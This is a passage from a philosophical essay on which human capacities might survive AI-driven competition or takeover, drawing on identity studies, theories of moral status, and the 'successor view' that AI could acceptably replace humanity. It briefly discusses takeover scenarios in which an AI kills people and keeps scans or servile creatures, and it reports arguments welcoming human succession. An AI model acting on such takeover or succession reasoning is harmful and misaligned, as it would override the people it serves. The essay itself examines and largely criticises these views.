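A less honest version of her operations would be harder to detect. Her employer might fit a part that kept producing the words "I feel fine". Chalmers's argument would not apply to that part either, because it would match only her outward behaviour, not the detailed organisation behind it. If his argument works, it supports the view that a faithful emulation would be conscious. It does not support the same conclusion about a mind that someone has simplified to save money, which is the kind of mind selective retention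 mostly involves.

### What people think changes a person

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) studied which losses people think change who someone is. Across five experiments with 872 Americans, the loss of moral traits ranked first every time.

In one experiment, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident in 2049. Different readers were told of different after-effects, and all of them then rated whether the patient was still Jim, on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing else had changed and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires. Only the loss of his conscience raised the average above the neutral point of 4, to 4.8.

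In another, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait permanently and rated how much the person would change, from 0% to 100%. Some of the averages were:

| What the pill removes | Change to the person |
|---|---|
| Recognising loved ones | 69% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64% |
| The ability to feel pain | 58% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53% |
| Knowledge of maths | 45% |
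| Knowing how to play the piano | 30% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20% |

Improvements counted too, since a pill that removed psychopathy scored 74%. The ratings also conflict with Parfit's suggestion about distinctive traits. Empathy hardly distinguishes one person from another, because nearly everyone has some, yet it scored far higher than playing the piano.

Another 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89% of the pairs that included it, intelligence in 38% and being funny in 23%. By these people's standards, a colleague would still be much the same person if they stopped joking, but not if they stopped caring about anybody. Bostrom's fear that humour would disappear is therefore mainly about how good the future would be.

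In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols then looked at real losses. They recruited 248 people, most of them married to a patient, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants rated how often the patient seemed like a stranger, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (all the time). The averages were 2.30 for frontotemporal dementia, 2.02 for Alzheimer's and 1.41 for ALS, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

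A statistical model then estimated how strongly each symptom was associated with perceived change in identity, with the other symptoms held equal. One standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived change in identity. The figure for difficulty with language was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was the only reliable predictor. The estimate for memory loss in that group was 0.28, which might be chance or a real effect that a sample of 114 was too small to confirm. The volunteers were not a random sample, and a study of this kind can't prove what caused what.

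Competition would keep engineering skill but might eliminate sympathy and conscience. By the standards of the people in these studies, that is close to the worst possible selection of capacities to keep. If Nora lost her sympathy, her husband would probably feel that he had lost her, even if her memory and professional judgement were perfect.

But the findings may not be about numerical identity. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018) objected that people who say a man is "not the same person" usually mean that he is very different. De Freitas and his co-authors (2018) replied that people do take moral goodness to define a person, so someone who loses it ceases to be that person.

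Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, tested the objection by telling 183 people the story of Jim and asking how many people were in it, apart from the doctors. They excluded 12 who answered three or more. Among the remaining participants who read that the patient had no conscience after the operation, 93% counted one person. This group also agreed strongly that the patient was born in Chicago, where Jim grew up, but was less willing to call him "still Jim" than participants who read that he was unchanged.

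Everett and colleagues found something closer to a judgement of identity. In their story about swapped brains, 18% of people said that neither patient was their loved one when the operation had no mental effects, and 40% said so when both patients had lost their consciences. Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, suggests that people use two standards at once. If a kind man turned cruel after an accident, people could accept that he was still the same person, with a right to the money in his bank account, and also say that, deep down, he wasn't really the man they knew.

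Even if everyone agreed that Nora had gone, they could be wrong. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people attend to moral traits because these show who will make a good friend or partner. That is a reason to care about the traits, but it isn't evidence about when a person ceases to exist. If Olson is right, the husband whose wife calls him a stranger has changed terribly but still exists.

The findings are more relevant to what matters in survival, because that depends partly on what people care about. But they mostly show what people care about in others. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memory loss may matter more to the person who suffers it than to her friends. Nora and her husband could reasonably disagree about which operation was the worst.

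### Whether the survivors would be human

Biologists disagree about how to define a species, but they generally rely on ancestry and interbreeding rather than a list of abilities. The children in Pakistan who could not feel pain were as human as anyone else. By this standard, humanity would survive in a world of permanently sedated people but would have died out in a world of ems, even if the ems had every human thought and feeling. The office creatures in *AI 2027* are said to be to humans what corgis are to wolves. Many biologists class dogs as a subspecies of wolf, so if that comparison is accurate, even these creatures might qualify as human.

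The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a human way of life and opposes changes that would go too far beyond it. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) quotes his distinction between moderate enhancement, which he accepts, and radical enhancement, which he rejects. Moderate enhancement improves abilities "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", while radical enhancement greatly exceeds those levels. Becoming as fast as a champion sprinter would be moderate, but dramatically outrunning Usain Bolt or outliving Jeanne Calment, who reached 122, would be radical.

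In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that what is valuable for one kind of being may not be valuable for another. Radically enhanced people might lose the experiences and commitments that make human lives worth living. Even if they were pleased with the exchange, that would not show it was good for the people they used to be.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as health, thinking or emotion, far beyond what any human can reach without new technology. In his example, someone celebrates a 170th birthday in perfect health, enjoys music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music, and still works hard to help people in trouble.

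A being needs only one such capacity to meet the definition of posthuman, so a version of Nora with superhuman mathematical ability and no feelings would qualify. Bostrom says that some posthuman lives would be "wretched and horrible", so he and Agar could agree about Nora. They disagree about people who gain new abilities and keep the old ones, which doesn't happen in most scenarios of selective retention.

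Bostrom lists conditions under which a person would most clearly survive the change. She gains or improves capacities, loses none, and can still use the old ones. The change is gradual, and she chooses each step freely and competently. She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the change fits the story she tells of her own life. He thinks she could survive in the ways that matter even if some of these conditions weren't met. Nora's operations are gradual, and she may have agreed to them, but they fail nearly every other condition.

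His best argument is that everyone has already been through something similar. An adult has far greater mental powers than an infant but has lost a few, such as the ability to learn a language without an accent, and nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all radical change is a kind of death. But growing up adds far more than it takes away, so it is a poor comparison for Nora's case, which is much closer to dementia.

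### Slow change, free choice and selection

Dementia also shows that a slow loss can still be harmful. The relatives in Strohminger and Nichols's study had first noticed symptoms an average of eight years earlier. A slow change can preserve continuity in Parfit's sense, and it gives people time to stop it, but it can end in the same loss as a fast one.

Whether a person freely chose the loss makes more difference. A woman who gives up her sense of smell for a better memory has not suffered the same wrong as one whose employer removes it overnight. But one choice can change the person who makes the next. Blackford points out that radical enhancement would alter the values by which people later judged it. He thinks people have to choose by the values they have now, and he sees some reason to proceed in small steps. Small steps are safest when they leave intact the capacities people use to judge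 them. If the first step reduced Nora's concern for other people, she might agree to the second for reasons that would have appalled her before.

Competition also makes it hard to tell which choices are voluntary. An upload in Moravec's market might agree to give up its sense of humour only because it could not otherwise pay for its computing.

Selection can also remove a capacity from a population without changing any individual. If employers copied only people who cared little about friendship, eventually hardly anyone would care about it. Locke's, Parfit's and Olson's accounts of personal identity give no grounds for objecting to this, because everyone remains the same person for as long as he or she lives. Anything wrong with the outcome must concern the people who died without successors like them, or the kind of population that remains.

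### Stored genomes and brain scans

*AI 2027* ends with a memory bank of human brain scans and animal and plant genomes. A genome alone does not preserve an individual. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA but are two people. Someone grown from a dead woman's genome would be her much younger twin, with none of her memories. Human genomes might preserve the species, if something could use them to produce living people who then had children in the usual way.

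A brain scan preserves more, but only on some theories. On Olson's view, a person is an animal, so she died when the animal did, and running the scan would make something new that falsely remembers being her. On a view like Parfit's, running an accurate scan would give her everything that matters in survival, even though a computer had replaced her brain. If the AI ran two copies, neither would be the only one, but Parfit would not regard that as a serious loss.

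A stored scan does nothing until someone runs it. A patient under deep anaesthesia isn't thinking or feeling anything either, and certainly still exists, but the patient has a living brain that will work again when the drug wears off. If survival requires only psychological continuity, whether the AI's victims have died for good depends on what it does with their scans afterwards. Even if it waited a thousand years to run a person's scan, that person would not have died for good.

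Agar rejects uploading with an argument like Pascal's wager. If computers can't be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle believed, anyone who destroys her brain to upload herself dies, and an unconscious machine takes her place. If computers can be conscious, she gains something, but medicine might have given her much of it without the risk, so she should refuse. This is sensible advice for a healthy person with a choice, but it doesn't apply to people whom an AI has already killed and scanned. Running their scans would leave them no worse off even if it didn't bring them back, though the copies might suffer.

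Whoever ran the scans could also decide how much of each person to restore. To get advice about a bridge, an AI might run Nora's scan for an hour and leave out her grief for everyone who had died, since the grief would distract her from the work.

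## Whether human worth lies in capacities

If a superintelligence could keep any human ability it liked and left out friendship, that would not show that friendship had never been worth much. Whether competition or an AI's drives determine which capacities survive, a capacity survives because it is useful for competing or for satisfying those drives. That usefulness is instrumental value, and it is no evidence about the capacity's final value, meaning its worth for its own sake.

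A capacity can be good even where it has no economic value. A sense of humour is worth nothing to a firm that sells accounting services and a great deal to one that sells comedies, but the jokes are equally good in both. Success under competition doesn't show that a trait is good, either, since deceit might flourish for years among competing AI systems.

A better version of the argument treats the superintelligence as an expert whose choices may be evidence of what is valuable, because it knows far more than any human. But an expert's choice is evidence of value only if value influenced the choice. A traffic engineer who recommends demolishing a cathedral to widen a road may know more about the building than anyone in the congregation, but his recommendation is evidence only about traffic.

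Suppose Anna is 90% sure that friendship has final value. An AI whose only goal is steel has, say, a 95% chance of dropping friendship whether or not friendship has final value, so when Anna learns that it did, she should still be 90% sure. Another AI sincerely investigates what has final value, gets the answer right 99% of the time, and drops whatever it concludes has no final value. If that AI dropped friendship, Anna's confidence should fall to about 8%. So people would have good reason to listen to a superintelligence that was trying to find out what is valuable. But a market isn't trying to find this out, and neither is an AI that keeps office creatures because it likes approval.

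Dean Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* imagines companies in which human involvement only slows the business down, so owners have a strong incentive to leave everything to machines. People would be useless to these companies, but they might still do very well if the machines held them in "high intrinsic regard", and might become irrelevant if not.

None of this explains what does give people their worth. Many philosophers think worth rests on capacities, though not the marketable ones. If they are right, some capacities may matter more than others, and a machine might have more of them than any human.

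### Definitions that count only tasks

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that people devalue human capacities by how they define intelligence, before any AI selects among those capacities. Researchers used to describe artificial general intelligence as a machine equal to the human mind, including its self-awareness. OpenAI's charter instead describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid activities such as playing with one's own children.

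At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be "superhuman" just because it solved problems faster. Bengio asked whether she thought her brain was a machine. She accepts that brains might be computers of some kind, but she complained that he would not at first agree that human intelligence goes far beyond what current AI can do. She points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people, and that Superman counts as superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts.

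OpenAI's charter defines a type of machine and makes no claim about what a person is worth. Bengio's warnings about losing control of AI also depend only on a definition based on performance, since a system could seize a power grid without being able to enjoy music. Vallor says current systems have no inner life, but researchers disagree about this.

Her argument is more convincing about habits of measurement. Schools that judge children by test scores tend to neglect the love of reading. She would judge companies by their effects on health and social trust rather than by their share price. She would also give AI the jobs that people find meaningless, such as filing tax forms. A capacity that no one measures is also easy to leave out of an AI's objective. The usual definition of superintelligence leaves out some capacities too, because it mentions only cognitive tasks.

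### Worth based on what a being can feel and want

A being has moral status if the way others treat it matters for its own sake. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer argues that this depends on having interests, which requires being able to suffer or enjoy things. A boy who kicks a stone along a road doesn't harm the stone, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Singer thinks that similar interests deserve equal weight whoever has them, and that ignoring a mouse's pain because the mouse isn't human is speciesism, a prejudice like racism. He treats killing differently from causing pain, because he thinks a being that has plans and sees itself as existing over time usually loses more by dying.

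Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) argues that a being's stake in staying alive depends on how closely its present mind is connected to the one that would enjoy its future. An animal with little memory or foresight has a weaker connection, and so a smaller stake.

Theories that base worth on capacities explain why it is wrong to torture a mouse but fine to break a stone. They also apply to aliens and machines, because they don't depend on DNA. They imply that the race ending of *AI 2027* is wrong because the AI kills billions of beings who have plans.

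The best-known objection concerns people with severe cognitive disabilities. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who can't speak and needs help with nearly everything. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005), Kittay objects to theories that rank people like Sesha with animals of supposedly similar abilities. She thinks such comparisons misdescribe the people, since Sesha loves music and is very affectionate. She also argues that every human being is some mother's child, and that belonging among human beings, like belonging to a family, requires no test of ability.

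Singer can reply that Sesha's pains and pleasures already count in full, and that he wants people to treat animals better, not to treat disabled people worse. McMahan thinks parents have special reasons to care for their child, but that these don't explain why strangers should have the same reasons. He accepts that the most severely impaired people and some animals are closer in moral status than most people believe. Many readers see that conclusion as a good reason to reject the theory. But Kittay's description of her daughter suggests a way to improve it. Loving someone and enjoying music are capacities, and philosophers may have given them too little weight compared with abstract thought.

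Selective retention raises another problem for these theories. If killing people is especially wrong because they can plan for the future, an AI could make killing them less wrong by first removing this ability. One reply is that removing the ability was itself a terrible wrong, because the victims had full moral status at the time. But this reply doesn't apply to creatures that an AI made without the ability, since they never lost anything. If the office creatures couldn't look ahead, then on these theories killing them would be less serious than killing their human ancestors.

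### Beings with more of what matters

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Someone who wanted only to maximise total wellbeing would give these minds all the resources and let humans die out.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Total wellbeing would be almost as high as if humans got nothing. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would be 100 times the size of today's economy. The compromise makes sense for anyone unsure which moral view is right, but a superintelligence certain that only total wellbeing mattered would still see the human share as a waste.

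McMahan considers limiting such comparisons with a threshold of mental capacity, above which everyone would have the same moral status. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compares this kind of equality to that of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the centre. On this view, neither a genius nor a superintelligence would have more right to life than a shop assistant.

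Humans tend to set the threshold for moral status just low enough to include ordinary human adults, and a superintelligence might set a higher one that excluded them. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that anyone has explained what a status higher than a person's would be. If status depends on the ability to give and respond to reasons, a being that does this better than others needn't have a higher status. This is a good reason for a superintelligence to treat people as equals, but it would have to care about such reasons to act on it.

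### Dignity and what people are owed

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished between price and dignity. Something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace a thing that has dignity. His examples apply well to scenarios in which AI keeps only some human capacities. Skill and hard work have a market price, while wit, imagination and humour have a price that depends on taste. Keeping promises and being kind on principle have dignity.

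Bostrom's economy would therefore keep things with a market price and lose some that people merely enjoy. Kant would have worried much more about losing the ability to act on moral principle. He did not restrict dignity to humans, so a machine with this ability would also have dignity, but no more than a person has, because dignity doesn't come in amounts.

Infants and some disabled people can't act on moral principle, so Kittay's objection also applies to Kant's theory. Some Kantians reply that dignity belongs to any being whose kind normally develops this ability. But then dignity depends partly on species membership, and these Kantians have to explain why that should matter.

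The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, says that people's worth comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on what they can do or have achieved, so an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering all have it in full. The note warns that comparing human intelligence too closely with AI can lead people to value one another for the work they do. The Turing test counts a machine as intelligent if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's, and the note criticises it for considering only certain intellectual tasks. In the note's view, human reason is part of everything a person does, including loving and choosing. On this view, a module that reasoned but did none of these other things would not have kept human intelligence in the full sense.

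Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Pope Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on workers' rights. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points.

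On the Vatican's view, no AI could reduce anyone's worth by taking away an ability. But people who don't believe in God will want another reason to hold this view, and the most common suggestions again base worth on capacities, species or relationships. The Vatican's note also says that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, so it gives little guidance on how to treat a machine that could think.

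In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Martha Nussbaum asks instead what people are owed. She defines a capability as a real opportunity to do or be something, and lists ten: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the senses and thought, emotions, practical reason, relationships with others, relationships with other species, play, and control over one's surroundings. She argues that governments owe everyone at least a minimum of each, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Her list includes play, which Frankena's longer list of values doesn't mention.

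Nussbaum's list describes opportunities that a society owes people, not purposes they must fulfil. A society that gives someone no chance to play wrongs her, though choosing never to play would be no failure on her part. Similarly, a person who is fasting has a capability that a starving person lacks, because she could eat. An economy that kept human skill but left nobody free to love or play would therefore wrong people even if they all worked happily.

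In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum discusses Sesha and extends the capabilities approach to animals, arguing that each species is owed opportunities suited to its way of life. This approach is harder to apply to a newly designed species, because an AI could make a creature with no need for play and then provide everything it did need. Nussbaum could object only by saying that the AI should judge the creature by human standards or that it should not have made such a creature.

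### Loyalty to humans and to what already exists

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans either matter or don't. He thinks that humans matter to humans, and that "he is a human being" can be a good reason to help someone without reference to the person's abilities. He does not accept that favoring humans in this way is like racism.

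Williams imagines benevolent and reasonable aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid people painlessly of their prejudices and, where necessary, of some of their cultural peculiarities. The aliens mean well, but they would keep only some human traits. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to favour their own species might have to help the aliens on principle. Williams thinks the question would then be "Which side are you on?"

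Singer replied that people have often used this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone who doubted their own side, and that we should ask which side is right. Williams could answer that people in an ethnic conflict can appeal to their common humanity, while humans and aliens have none. But humans and aliens might both be able to reason and suffer, which would be enough for Singer.

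*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes an ethic based on what humans need to continue as a species. It allows that a conscious AI might have moral value, but says people shouldn't let this undercut their own. By the same reasoning, every other species has its own values, usually including survival, so an AI could be just as entitled to favour itself. The paper treats conflicts between species as the next problem to solve.

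*How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, goes further and takes as an axiom that a future has moral worth only if it is recognisably human. Hoel argues that present-day ethics stops making sense for beings very different from us; for instance, it is unclear what murder would mean for a digital mind that could copy itself without limit. This is a good reason to be uncertain about such a future, but not to conclude that it would be worthless.

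G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) defends existing things without claiming that they are the best possible. If someone destroyed a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, Cohen thinks the gain would not simply cancel the loss. People value particular things as well as their qualities. Cohen was attached to an eraser he had used since the 1960s and didn't want a new one, even though it would have worked better. By the same reasoning, replacing people with somewhat happier or cleverer beings could be a mistake.

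Cohen allows that a large enough gain could justify a loss, and he does not defend existing injustice. His principle is also not limited to humans. If humanity had died out and millions of conscious machines were living good lives, the principle would protect the machines from being replaced with humans.

### The successor view

Supporters of the successor view think AI could acceptably replace humanity if it had the capacities that matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says such ideas are gaining momentum. It contrasts Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI, with the more moderate position of the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who opposes human torment and destruction.

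Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

People can believe this prediction without being glad about it, just as they can know they will die without looking forward to it. Sutton accepts that some successions would be bad, but he has other reasons for welcoming the change. One is that people have wanted to understand intelligence for thousands of years, and building it would show that they had succeeded. He also sees AI as a great new stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, in which design takes over from reproduction. In a February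 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he said people should embrace this with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Williams would deny that the universe has a point of view from which this is progress. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that many people who hold such views confuse evolution with goodness. Evolution could produce AI systems in perpetual conflict, which would be bad for the AIs too. He adds that even for people who want AI to settle the galaxies, slower development would lose at most a few galaxies a year. Sutton also expects designers to understand the minds they create, but companies train current AI models and often can't tell what drives the models have acquired.

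Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too. He would rather give AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children, without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone agrees on, but thought that changes should be voluntary. This condition rules out an AI that kills everyone, and perhaps any succession that many people refuse.

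Hanson bases his version of the successor view on descent. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that today's AIs are literally our descendants, because evolution also works through culture and AIs are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can. He would favour descendants that inherit more from us, need more support, do less harm to other descendants and are more likely to spread. An AI that killed its makers would do very badly on the harm criterion. Hanson's definition is extremely broad, since it counts pebbles that someone sets moving by kicking other pebbles. One reader objected that people care about particular humans and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such.

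In *A Worthy Successor* (2023), Faggella describes an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers, so a paperclip maximiser without consciousness would not be worthy. The title of his podcast interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness the deciding condition.

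Consciousness alone is a weak reason for humans to step aside for AI. Most people wouldn't give their house to a stranger just because he was conscious and more talented, and Faggella's wider test doesn't explain why the successor couldn't live alongside humans. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors where former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI could remain a tool. Keeping AI as a tool might be unfair to AIs that turned out to be conscious, but sharing the world with them would not require replacing humans.

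### Which capacities a successor would need

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by Scott Alexander, starts with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander could agree with either man, depending on what the digital life was like. He might accept robots that had hopes, made art and remembered humanity fondly, even if people could not understand their art. He would see nothing good in unconscious machines that killed everyone and turned the galaxy into paperclips.

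Advanced AI would probably keep some human interests. Almost any AI would study physics, because physics helps with almost any goal. Music is less likely to survive, since it may be a by-product of how human brains developed, and some art may exist mainly to impress other people. Alexander is also unsure whether consciousness would continue, or whether AIs would be separate individuals, since millions of copies of a model might work together more like one mind than a nation. He does not expect people to keep these capacities alive by merging with AI, because merging would rewire so much of the brain that it might no longer be theirs.

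Alexander then supposes that the successors do have all these capacities. He imagines an alien fleet with the same capacities coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, and he expects even Page to side with the humans. He compares the humans to Native Americans who resisted English colonists, and says nobody would call that resistance racist. He argues that humans have rights to life, liberty and property however advanced the aliens are, and that aliens who ignored these rights would be less advanced than they thought.

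These rights would not protect people from a peaceful decline. In Alexander's hopeful story, humans might die out because they found robots more fun than real relationships. If everyone chose this freely, it would violate nobody's rights. Williams and Cohen could still regret it, because something valuable to humans would have disappeared. Nussbaum would ask whether people had kept a real opportunity to live differently.

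### Futures that keep only one capacity

Three extreme futures show how much these views differ. In the first, minds reason brilliantly without feeling anything. In the second, minds are in constant bliss but understand nothing. In the third, human-like creatures spend all day approving of an AI's work. The table applies each view to each resulting world, leaving aside any killing that produced it.

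| Basis of worth | Only reasoning | Only happiness | Only approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests (Singer) | Worthless if nobody can feel anything | Good, perhaps extremely good | Good if the creatures enjoy it |
| Moral agency (Kant) | Dignity remains if the minds can act on principle | No dignity remains | No dignity remains if the creatures can only approve |
| Capabilities (Nussbaum) | No emotion or play | No practical reason or control over one's life | Very few of the ten capabilities |
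| Creation in God's image | Software has no human dignity | Any surviving humans have full dignity | Creatures that are still human have full dignity |
| Loyalty to existing humans (Williams, Cohen) | Humanity is gone | A great loss, even if the minds are human | A poor substitute for the people they replaced |
| A worthy successor | Unworthy without consciousness | Unworthy if the minds stop developing | Unworthy for the same reason |

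Kant's view is favourable to a future in which humans keep only their reason, provided that reason includes the capacity to act on moral principle. A mind that could only work out how to achieve goals, such as building a bridge, would lack dignity, and something of equal value could replace it.

The future of pure happiness resembles a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which a machine could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along. Nearly half of those told nothing about their life outside chose to stay. The refusals may come partly from attachment to the life people already have, which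 Cohen would consider a good reason.

Approval is the hardest of the three to judge. Singer would need to know whether the office creatures enjoyed their work, while Kant would ask whether they could refuse it. On the Vatican's view, they might have the same dignity as anyone else if they were still human, however little they could do. The AI would then have wronged them by making them for its own use, even if they were all happy with it.
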